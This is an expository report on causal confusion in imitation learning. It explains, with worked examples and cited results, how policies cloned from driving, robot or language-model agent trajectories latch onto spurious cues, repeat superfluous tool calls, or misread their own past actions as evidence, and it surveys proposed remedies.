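# Causal confusion in policies trained on recorded action trajectories

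## What does a policy learn from recorded actions?

A system that learns a task by copying records of someone else doing it can come to rely on whatever accompanied good actions in the records, rather than on what caused them. This failure is called causal confusion. The best-known example is a car that brakes on the wrong cue. Many language-model agents that search the web, call tools and write code are now trained the same way, and some have a related problem in which they repeat steps that did not help the agent they learned from.

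A trajectory is the full, ordered record of one attempt at a task: what the agent observed, what it did (including tool calls) and how the attempt ended. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The person or model that produced the trajectories is called the teacher, or the expert in older papers, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

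### What enters the loss

Behaviour cloning turns trajectories into a policy by ordinary supervised learning. The developer cuts each trajectory into pairs, a history h (everything observed and done up to that moment) and the action a that the teacher took next, and trains the student to predict a from h. Training drives down the average, over all N recorded steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the recorded action:

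L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | h)

Here π_θ is the student's policy and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The loss at a step is 0.105 if the student gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives that action a probability of 0.1. Developers of language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning on trajectories.

With enough data and a large enough network, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's frequencies. If the teacher reopened a file after 30 of 100 identical histories, the student with the lowest loss reopens it with probability 0.3. The loss has no term for the teacher's reasons or for what the action accomplished.

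In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a coding agent receives a bug report that a function called `parse_date` crashes on an empty string. The teacher's trajectory has six steps.

| Step | Action (the student learns to predict this) | Observation (the student only reads this) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search the repository for `parse_date` | One match, in `dates.py` |
| 2 | Open `dates.py` | The source code of the function |
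| 3 | Open `dates.py` again | The same source code |
| 4 | Edit the function to handle an empty string | Edit saved |
| 5 | Run the tests | All pass |
| 6 | Submit the patch | Outcome: success |

The policy is trained to imitate all six actions. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for coding agents, formalizes this setup and also treats any reasoning the teacher wrote before the actions as a target. Observations are used only as part of the history for later steps. Opening the file a second time therefore gets its own loss term, just like the edit that fixed the bug.

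Step 3 is a superfluous step, meaning that removing it would not have changed the outcome of that attempt. Step 5 is also superfluous, because the tests passed and the agent submitted the patch it already had. If the tests had failed, the run would have mattered. The definition applies to a single attempt, so calling step 5 superfluous does not mean that testing is a bad habit. But a student that has seen a test run before nearly every submission may run the tests even after correcting a typo in a comment. This is a ritual tool call, which the agent makes because the records usually contain a call at that point, whether or not it needs the result.

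Developers rarely train a policy on everything a teacher does. In the standard recipe for coding agents, as *From Patches to Trajectories* describes it, they sample several attempts at each task from the teacher, run the task's tests on each final patch and keep the trajectories whose patches pass. This is called outcome filtering. The outcome only decides whether a trajectory enters the training set, so a passing trajectory enters with all its steps, including any that did not help produce the patch.

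### The light on the dashboard

The standard example of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). One network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second network of the same design trains on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. The second network then drives well on the road, but the first drives poorly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on. The car example is an illustration, and the paper's measurements come from simulated control tasks and video games.

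The wrong rule can match the driver in almost every frame. Suppose a minute of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, contains one two-second stop for a pedestrian. The driver brakes in 20 consecutive frames out of 600. The light lags by one frame, so it is on in the last 19 of those 20 frames and in the frame after them. The rule "brake if and only if the light is on" then agrees with the driver in 598 frames. It fails in the frame where braking starts and in the frame just after braking ends, which are the only two frames where the driver's action changes.

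The pedestrian is a cause, meaning an input that influenced the expert's action. The dashboard light is a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the action in the records but does not influence it. The correlation comes from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither causes the other. For de Haan and colleagues, the confounder is the previous state and the driver's action in it. The driver was already braking, which switched on the light and makes it likely that the driver is still braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) traces the correlation further back, to the hazard that made the driver brake, and calls the error the latching problem because the imitator latches on to correlations between the current action and the history before it. In *GABRIL* (2025), which proposes gaze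 data as a remedy, a traffic light replaces the pedestrian as the cause, and the dashboard light is again the nuisance variable.

In de Haan and colleagues' car example, the camera also shows the pedestrian, so the policy has all the information it needs, plus one input that misleads it.

### Seeing the light on, and switching it on

Setting a variable from outside changes an outcome only if the variable is a cause of it, not merely a correlate. This is called an intervention, written do(x), and it differs from observing that the variable took the value x. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer wants to know how the sprinkler's running time affects the slipperiness of the pavement. The season affects both the running time and the rain. If the farmer looks up the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes,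 he also selects for a season and its weather. If he sets the sprinkler to ten minutes himself, the season no longer affects the running time. In the calculation, conditioning on the running time d weights each season t by p(t | d), while intervening weights it by its overall frequency p(t). The probabilities of rain given the season, and of slipperiness given rain and sprinkler, stay the same.

The dashboard works the same way. In the invented minute of driving, P(brake | light on) is 19/20, or 0.95, and P(brake | light off) is 1/580. If a mechanic wires the light to a separate switch and turns it on at random moments, the driver still brakes only for the pedestrian, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the overall rate of braking, 20/600 or about 0.03. But if the mechanic puts a dummy on the road, the driver brakes.

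In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) describe the general problem as a difference between conditional and interventional probabilities. P(brake | light on) is close to 1, but P(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when someone switches the light on, equals P(brake), which is far lower. Behaviour cloning fits the conditional probability. Schulte and Poupart propose a causal version of the objective, in which the student matches what the expert would do if someone put the expert into a given state, but they leave its development to future research.

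A policy that only had to predict a human driver's next action could use the brake light without harm. But when the policy drives, its own actions lead to the situations it meets next, and these can differ from the recorded ones, a problem called distribution shift. In the recordings, the light comes on when a human who is watching the road brakes, but when the policy drives, the light comes on when the policy brakes. A policy that brakes only when the light is on therefore never starts to brake, and if something else switches the light on, it never stops braking. Testing on held-out recordings of the human driver doesn't reveal this failure, because the old correlation still holds in them.

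### Mistaking the trigger and mistaking the effect

The discussion of the car so far concerns which inputs the expert responded to. The word "confusion" also covers mistakes about which steps of a successful trajectory produced the success. We can call a mistake about inputs a trigger error, which gets P(action | do(input)) wrong, and a mistake about steps an effect error, which gets P(success | do(action)) wrong. Schulte and Poupart illustrate the gap between correlation and effect with visits to the doctor, which correlate with illness even though staying away from the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier.

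The dashboard light is an example of a trigger error. The recorded driver braked when he should have and the braking worked, so only the student's cue is wrong. An effect error could arise if the recorded driver habitually taps the brake twice before every motorway exit. Every trip ends safely, so the outcome filter keeps every trajectory, and the student learns to tap twice before exits. The student has the trigger right, since approaching an exit did prompt the taps, but the taps contributed nothing to the safe arrival.

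A policy trained by behaviour cloning does not estimate the effects of actions, because its loss does not include outcomes. The developer introduces the error about effects earlier, by keeping the successful trajectories and treating every step in them as worth copying. A policy that imitates those trajectories perfectly also reproduces their useless steps.

Language-model agents make both errors. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, found a trigger error that comes from imitation. They tested models fine-tuned on teacher trajectories after renaming the available actions, without changing the tasks, what each action did or the written description of its function. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model trained this way, scored 61.2 in the shopping environment WebShop with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with meaningless tokens. GPT-3.5, a comparison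 model without such training, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with meaningless tokens. GPT-5-mini, another comparison model, held up with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with meaningless tokens, so renaming can also hurt models without this training. But AgentLM-14B failed even with synonyms, which suggests that its calls depended more on an action's familiar name than on its function.

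Reinforcement learning, like imitation, can produce trigger errors. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agents trained by reinforcement learning that run web searches on mathematics problems because of an irrelevant tag in the prompt.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, that the model Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly after 15 tool calls. The first call was a search that found the trial the question was about, and the second fetched the page. Seven of the next nine calls repeated searches for the same trial identifier, and three Python runs then looked for the right field name in one response. After Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to make fewer calls, it reached the same answer in three.

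The 15-call run came from the base model, before that training, so it is not evidence that copying trajectories caused the waste. But a teacher's recorded data can include runs like this one. Because the answer is correct, an outcome filter would keep the run, and a student trained on it would learn to imitate every repeated search.

Deciding whether a particular call was superfluous also means answering a harder kind of causal question than the one about the dashboard light. Schulte and Poupart distinguish what-if queries (what would follow if the agent chose differently here?) from hindsight queries, which also take the known outcome into account. "This attempt succeeded; would it have succeeded without step 3?" is a hindsight query. By their analysis, an agent that learns from its own experience can answer what-if queries from ordinary conditional probabilities, but it still needs a causal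 model to answer hindsight queries.

The classic imitation-learning papers study trigger errors. De Haan and colleagues' term "causal misidentification" refers to cloned policies that fail because they misidentify the causes of expert actions, whether or not those actions did any good. Superfluous tool calls are mainly effect errors, but a single call can involve both. For example, the searches set off by Yang and colleagues' tag have the wrong trigger and don't improve the answer. Fixing one error can also leave the other in place. Masking the dashboard stops the car from relying on its light but doesn't remove the double tap before the exit. Similarly, if a developer deleted every repeated search from a teacher's file, the student could still fail when someone renames the search tool.

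## Why can a policy predict the expert better and act worse?

A designer can mask a brake light, but most traces of a driver's past actions are harder to remove because they are part of the scene the driver has to watch. A car's speed reflects how long the driver has been pressing the throttle, and two successive camera frames show whether the car is moving.

These traces create a feedback loop. The expert's actions change what the camera records a moment later. Experts mostly repeat their last action, so a network that can infer that action from the current observation can predict the next one well. Training favours this shortcut, and testing on held-out recordings does not reveal it. Once the policy is in control, its own actions leave the traces. If it brakes by mistake, the next frame shows a braking car, and because braking cars in the recordings usually went on braking, the policy becomes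 more likely to brake again.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a policy can get information about its last action. The policy can observe the action's effect on the world, such as a change in speed, or the developer can include past actions in the network's input. Language-model agents get this information directly, because the text they read before choosing their next tool call includes their earlier ones.

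### Right in 95% of frames, and stationary

Suppose a driver has two actions, brake and throttle, uses them equally often, and repeats the previous action in 95% of frames. A policy that copies the last action predicts the driver correctly 95% of the time and is wrong only when the driver switches actions. If this policy controls a stationary car with the brake on, it brakes in every frame, so the car never moves.

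Suppose a second policy ignores the last action and looks at the traffic light, but misreads it in 10% of frames. If both policies' probabilities are well calibrated, the policy that copies the last action has a loss of 0.20 and the one that reads the light has a loss of 0.33. A developer who compares them on held-out recordings will therefore pick the copying policy, even though it cannot set off from a stop.

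Giving the network both the last action and the apparent color of the light does not solve the problem. Suppose the last action was to brake and the light now looks green. If misreadings are independent of the last action, the weights are 0.95 × 0.10 for braking and 0.05 × 0.90 for throttle, so the best possible estimate of the probability of braking is 0.68. A policy that takes the more probable action therefore stays stopped even when the light is green.

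That estimate is correct for the recordings, where the last action is good evidence about the light because the driver saw the light clearly when choosing it. When the policy drives, the last action is its own previous guess, but the network still weights it as if the driver had chosen it.

### Adding the last action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving one policy the previous action and withholding it from another. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). The experts were trained by reinforcement learning, and the policies being tested learned by behaviour cloning.

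In the "confounded" version of each task, the observation included the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra input number whose position was not given to the learner. For the Atari games, it was a small symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens were unchanged. Both versions used identical networks and the same demonstrations.

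The original and confounded policies both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted, the original policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss than the original but earned less reward.

MountainCar also shows why a policy might rely on the previous action. That action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two variables that influenced the expert carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Ranking inputs by correlation alone would put the previous action, a nuisance variable, above one of the real causes.

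This comparison is clean because only the extra input differs, but it is artificial because de Haan and colleagues added the previous action deliberately. For a case in which nobody had deliberately added the misleading input, they turned to another group's driving experiment.

### A car that can see where it has been

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's own navigation system. Each policy saw the view from the windscreen and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which in some versions also showed the car's own past positions. Wang and colleagues compared policies with and without the past positions twice, once with the direction of travel at the top of the overhead picture and once with north at the top. De Haan and colleagues reproduce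 the two results from the direction-of-travel comparison.

| Overhead picture | Past positions shown | "Perplexity" on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
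| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" for the behaviour-cloning loss. Adding history lowered it from 0.989 to 0.834, which means that the typical probability given to the expert's action (the geometric mean) rose from about 0.37 to 0.43, out of nine possible actions. History therefore made the policy clearly better at predicting the expert, but when the policy drove, history roughly halved the distance between interventions and nearly doubled the collisions. The game's driver intervened whenever the car had been stuck or stationary for 30 seconds, so more interventions mean that the car got stuck more often, as one would expect of a policy that repeats itself.

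The spreads are wide, and the collision figures for the two direction-of-travel policies overlap. But the pattern is the same with north at the top, which makes chance a less likely explanation. History was the only addition that improved prediction but made driving worse. Adding a road map made prediction slightly worse and also shortened the distance between interventions.

De Haan and colleagues consider these numbers strong evidence of causal misidentification. Wang and colleagues attributed them to overfitting to the expert's data distribution, but did not test which inputs the history policy relied on. The table therefore shows that the history policy predicted the expert better and drove worse, but it does not establish the cause.

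### Copycats and cars that will not start

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigate the mechanism behind this failure, which they call the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observation history reveals those actions. Language-model agents plainly meet the second condition, but it is less obvious whether one tool call predicts the next as well as one frame of driving predicts the next.

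Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies were more predictable than the expert, as a copycat should be. They used behaviour cloning to train policies for six simulated robots. The policies received current and previous joint positions but no velocities. A small network then learned to predict each action from the nine before it. It predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Across the tasks, clones that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved from their resting position.

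Yet history still helped in five of the six tasks. HalfCheetah clones that saw one moment scored −38 on average, and those that saw two scored 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. A policy needs two sets of joint positions to tell how fast the robot is moving. Removing history altogether would have removed the shortcut, but also this information.

Speed poses the same difficulty in driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned an automated expert in the CARLA driving simulator. The policy received the car's speed as an input because it can't otherwise judge when to accelerate or brake. But in the vast majority of recorded frames where the car is stopped, such as at a red light, it stays stopped. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble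 starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Unlike the light on the dashboard, speed influences how a good driver acts, so masking it as a nuisance variable wouldn't solve the problem.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of test drives that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. Most of the best results came from the 10-hour set. They attribute this to a lack of variety: the extra hours came from the same small town and largely repeated the most common behaviour, including waiting. More recordings like these strengthen the correlation between being stopped and staying stopped, but add few examples of what makes a stopped car move again.

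### Is it a causal problem?

Spencer and colleagues accept that cloned policies rely on past actions, but they reject the causal explanation. They argue that the problem is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, which feedback makes worse. They trace it to too little data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's rule.

De Haan and colleagues named the previous state and action as the confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the state of the world x and the expert's action a are confounded only if P(a | do(x)) differs from P(a | x), and that the learner in de Haan's experiments can observe all the variables. In that case, behaviour cloning converges on the right answer given unlimited data that covers every situation.

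The brake light example is consistent with this, even though P(brake | light on) was far from P(brake | do(light on)), because those probabilities consider only the light, while the camera also shows the road. In the invented minute of driving, only the two frames where the driver starts and stops braking distinguish the correct rule from the wrong one. On this view, the policy fails because those two frames contribute very little to an average over 600.

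Spencer and colleagues describe when that matters with a bound on the damage. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's own situations and T the number of steps in an attempt. A mistake can carry the policy somewhere the expert never went, where it may err at every remaining step, so the expected number of wrong steps can grow as fast as T²ε. If the expert visited all those situations at least occasionally, the growth is slower:

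extra cost ≤ min(T·C·u·ε, T²ε)

C is the largest value, across all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation divided by how often the expert does. u is an upper limit on the harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. If harm is measured by counting wrong actions, u is 1. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and C equal to 3, the limit is 0.3 wrong actions per attempt. If the policy reaches any situation the expert never visited, C is infinite and the limit rises to 10.

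Plain cloning therefore works when the network can represent the expert's rule and has enough data to learn it, because ε then falls to zero, leaving no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that many standard benchmarks are this easy. With 25 expert trajectories, cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole and scored 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554. It did less well on Ant, a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against 4,186 with a very wide spread. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and they report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks.

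Cloning can also do well on harder problems. Codevilla and colleagues' best cloned policy completed 97% of drives in an empty version of its training town and 90% in an empty new town with new weather. In dense traffic, it completed 42% in the training town and 24% in the new one, which still matched or beat the other methods they compared.

De Haan and colleagues present causal misidentification as an effect of distribution shift, so they agree with Spencer and colleagues that the policy relies on a predictor that stops working once the policy acts. Some of the confounded policies did catch up when they had many more demonstrations. This supports the view of Spencer and colleagues, though they concede that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if the expert used information the learner cannot see. In practice, the two groups disagree about whether to collect more data and correct for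 the shift or to find out which inputs the expert responded to.

The traffic-light example falls between the two positions. If the network could read the light perfectly, it would learn to ignore the last action. As long as it misreads the light in 10% of frames, copying the last action remains the best prediction, however many recordings of the same kind it sees. Spencer and colleagues would class this as a network that cannot reproduce its expert, but the policy has still learned the wrong trigger.

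### When data is unlimited

Human demonstrations are expensive, so for years it was hard to test how much of the effect was due to scarce data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) avoids this problem by using a scripted demonstrator for simulated robot arms. The script imitates features of human demonstrations, including smooth movements, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. It generates up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on new examples continuously and has no fixed data set to overfit.

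In a basic task, Park and Levine compared policies that received only the current state with policies that also received the preceding 24 states, about half a second of movement. The policies with history had lower loss and predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately, yet they could perform worse when they controlled the arm. Scarce data cannot explain this result. Park and Levine averaged over only two training runs, but their result agrees with robotics reports of the same effect that they cite from 2019, 2021 and 2026.

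A policy that sees a history of 25 states may predict the expert better but act worse because it copies the last action, as in causal confusion. It may also be more fragile, because 25 states can differ from anything in the demonstrations in many more ways than one state can. Telling which explanation is right would require testing what the policy relies on, such as by changing the trace of the last action while leaving everything else in place.

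In another experiment, Park and Levine gave policies the same information but rescaled some of the numbers, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The training and validation losses were almost indistinguishable, but success at the task differed substantially, so a gap between prediction and performance doesn't require an extra input. The loss is computed only on the demonstrator's states, and policies that agree on those states can disagree on the ones they reach themselves. This supports Spencer and colleagues in that ordinary distribution shift is enough to break the link between loss and performance, but it doesn't show that distribution shift alone explains why history harms performance.

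Many large robot policies now use action chunking, which means they execute a short sequence of actions before taking a new observation. This also reduces how often a policy reacts to the traces of its own behaviour. In Park and Levine's simulations, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions, or half a second, did far better. But a policy that chose an action at every step from a slightly outdated state also performed well, though less well than chunking. The accumulation of small errors from frequent decisions is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

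A policy that uses chunking can still learn to depend on irrelevant objects in the scene. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained the Action Chunking Transformer, a widely used robot policy, to pass a cube from one simulated arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. When they removed the six cubes, performance dropped drastically, which showed that the policy had come to depend on them. This is a trigger error from imitation, but it needs no feedback from the policy's own actions, since the experimenters changed the scene.

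Neither experiment shows whether the largest robot models, trained on many tasks and given long histories, still repeat their own past actions. Park and Levine used simple simulated tasks and exact state measurements, and Chen and colleagues varied the scene without varying the history. The 2026 result does show that adding demonstrations does not always eliminate the harm from history.

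## What happens when the expert knew something the record omits?

In the dashboard example, the camera recorded everything the driver responded to, so enough varied data could in principle have corrected the policy. This isn't true when the expert acted on information missing from the record. In an example from *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice they can't see, but a policy trained on their driving doesn't get the forecast.

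Trajectories from language-model agents can also omit information the teacher used. The teacher may have followed a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that nobody saved, seen the reference solution, or written reasoning that its provider hides.

The policy can still try to infer what the expert knew. In the recordings, a driver who keeps up speed on a cold day probably knows that the road is clear. But when the policy is driving, its own speed is no evidence that the road is clear. If it interprets its speed the way it interpreted the expert's, it will infer that the road is safe because it is driving fast.

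### The prize and the frog

A sequence model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. It treats its own past actions as evidence about the task, as if an informed expert had chosen them. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. Someone watching the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is before seeing it:

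P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

An imitator doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random to match the records. If it picks box 1 and applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is there, although the real probability is still one half.

The correct calculation treats the imitator's choice as an intervention. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. The two calculations are:

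p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The only difference is p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened that box. It belongs in the calculation only when the expert, rather than the imitator, chose the box.

| What has happened | P(prize in 1), own action as evidence | P(prize in 1), own action as intervention |
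| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imitator opens box 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It finds the prize | 1 | 1 |
| It finds the frog | 0/0, undefined | 0 |

The bottom row is undefined because the expert never finds a frog. A trained network would still make a prediction there, but the records don't determine what it should be.

In this report's terms, self-delusion is a trigger error caused by imitation. The imitator bases its later actions on its own earlier guess instead of the knowledge that prompted the expert's actions.

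### Failures that raise confidence

In a longer game, the imitator gets feedback and could correct itself. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's choice, the weight for "arm 3 is best" is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each other arm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the failure. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. Under the mistaken calculation, the pull favours arm 3 by six to one and the failure counts against it by only three to one, so each further failure on arm 3 doubles the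 odds that it is the best arm rather than any given untried one.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each calculation. When the agent treated its past actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran both calculations for 2,000 steps while varying how often the expert erred and how noisy the feedback was. Where the mistaken calculation failed, the imitator kept pulling its first arm and was right one time in five, no better than chance. A small change in either setting could determine whether that calculation failed. A less reliable expert made imitation safer. If the expert pulled the best arm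 only 30% of the time and each other arm 17.5% of the time, a failed pull would lower the imitator's confidence, as it should.

These are exact calculations, so they don't show whether a trained network would make the same mistake. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by using behaviour cloning to train a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, on the five-armed game. They generated new expert data for every update so that the network could not overfit a small data set. The network learned to match the mistaken calculation closely, so it predicted the expert's actions well on the expert's trajectories but did much worse than the expert when it chose the arms itself.

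More data of the same kind would therefore not have helped, which is the exception that Spencer and colleagues concede.

### When the problem disappears

The imitator can safely treat its past actions as evidence if nothing relevant is hidden from it. Once the prize's location is given, for example, the imitator's choice of box can't change its estimate of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues add that the error from treating actions as evidence is also small when the observations are rich enough to identify the task, even if the record never states it.

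*Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. The policy can't respond to the sign, but if it sees the surrounding cars slow down, it may infer that it should slow down too. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the expert acts predictably and the environment responds noisily, because the expert's actions then reveal more than the observations do.

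Hidden context may matter less for some tool-using agents than for others. A coding agent that runs a test gets a fairly clear indication of whether its patch works. But if a teacher's hidden prompt contained a shop's refund rules, the student may never see anything in the conversation that reveals them.

### Letting the student act while the expert comments

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy with two training signals. For observations, they use factual teaching, in which the student predicts what will happen next and the loss compares its prediction with what did happen. For actions, they use counterfactual teaching, in which the student takes its own action and an expert who knows θ then reveals what the expert would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the student gave to the expert's action, but the student's own action goes into the history.

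Under this scheme, the student's past actions carry no information about θ beyond what it had already observed, so it can lower its loss by no longer treating them as clues. The drawback is that someone has to supply the expert's answer in whatever situation the student reaches. DAgger, an older algorithm designed for distribution shift, also relies on expert labels for these situations. Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger solved the problem in their three simulated control tasks.

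A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert in this procedure. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the student opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The developer could switch to another recording that begins with box 2, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that one. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence, because θ influenced which sequence the expert produced.

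### What demonstrations alone can reveal

Vuorio and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the correct policy from demonstrations alone under stronger assumptions: the hidden variable θ stays fixed within each trajectory, there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and the expert tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

The proof uses each trajectory to estimate how the environment responds to each action and how the expert behaves. When the student acts, it compares the responses to its own actions with those in each trajectory, ignoring how likely the expert was to choose the student's actions. It then acts as the expert did in the trajectories that match.

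The proof requires the expert to try everything, which is a demanding condition. The expert in the box game never opens the wrong box, so the proof doesn't apply there. Flawless demonstrations may also be a poor source for this method, since they don't show how the environment responds to mistakes.

In their practical method, Vuorio and colleagues let the student explore the environment. Because the student doesn't know θ, its exploratory actions don't reveal it, and a second network can learn to infer θ from the environment's responses alone. The student then clones the expert using the inferred value. The method clearly beat ordinary cloning on all three control tasks, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. It works without querying the expert but requires access to the environment.

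A developer who knows the causal structure can sometimes tell in advance whether imitation is possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds a suitable policy, if one exists, from a diagram showing which variables influence which and what the expert and imitator can each observe. In one of the paper's examples, a driver hears car horns that a video data set doesn't record. For language-model agents, drawing such a diagram would require knowing what the teacher had in its context, which is often the information the record omits.

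### Wind that nobody recorded

A hidden confounder can also distort the recorded actions when the expert has no private knowledge. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind keeps pushing the aircraft left, so in the records, being on the left is correlated with moving further left. A cloned policy can learn to steer further left when it is already on the left.

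Suppose the pilot always tries to correct half of any drift, so the intended movement is −0.5s, where s is the drift. The drift is the sum of z, where the aircraft would have been in still air, and u, the push of the wind. These are independent and vary by the same amount. The wind also affects the recorded movement, which is −0.5s + u. An ordinary regression of movement on drift then gives a slope of:

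−0.5 + Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u)) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

The clone learns not to correct its drift at all, although the pilot always tried to. In a stronger wind, the slope would become positive and the clone would steer away from the centre.

Swamy and colleagues use instrumental variable regression, a technique from econometrics. It relies on an instrument, a variable that affects the input but is independent of the confounder. An earlier state can serve as the instrument because later wind could not have influenced it. In the example, the learner predicts the drift from the aircraft's earlier position, which gives z, and then regresses the recorded movement on that prediction. The slope is −0.5, as the pilot intended.

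This method needs only recordings, but it assumes that the noise adds to the intended action and eventually becomes independent of earlier noise. If the wind lasts longer, the learner has to use an older state, which predicts the current one less well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* extends the method to cases where the expert also knows something the data omit. In its airline pricing example, experts know about seasonal events that aren't in the data, while operating costs they don't know about also affect the price. It's hard to see how the additive assumption would apply to an agent choosing between a web search and a file edit.

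### Students of teachers who had the answer

Suppose a customer-service teacher works for many shops, and each shop's refund period is in a system prompt that the developer later removes from the trajectories. The period is 30 days in 70% of trajectories and 14 days in the rest. The teacher never looks it up, so a student with the lowest possible loss doesn't either, and says "30 days" with probability 0.7. It may then act on this unchecked claim and approve a refund on day 20, even at a shop with a 14-day period, because the teacher only said "30 days" when it was true.

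Few studies have tested this directly in language models. A clean test would be to train two students on the same trajectories, one with the system prompt and one without, and count the claims each makes that neither the conversation nor a tool result supports. The 2026 experiments address related questions, mostly in mathematics.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 hard problems, with and without showing it the solution. When the model could see the solution, the average length of its responses fell from 13,054 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,873, and the average number of expressions such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 182.5 to 8.8.

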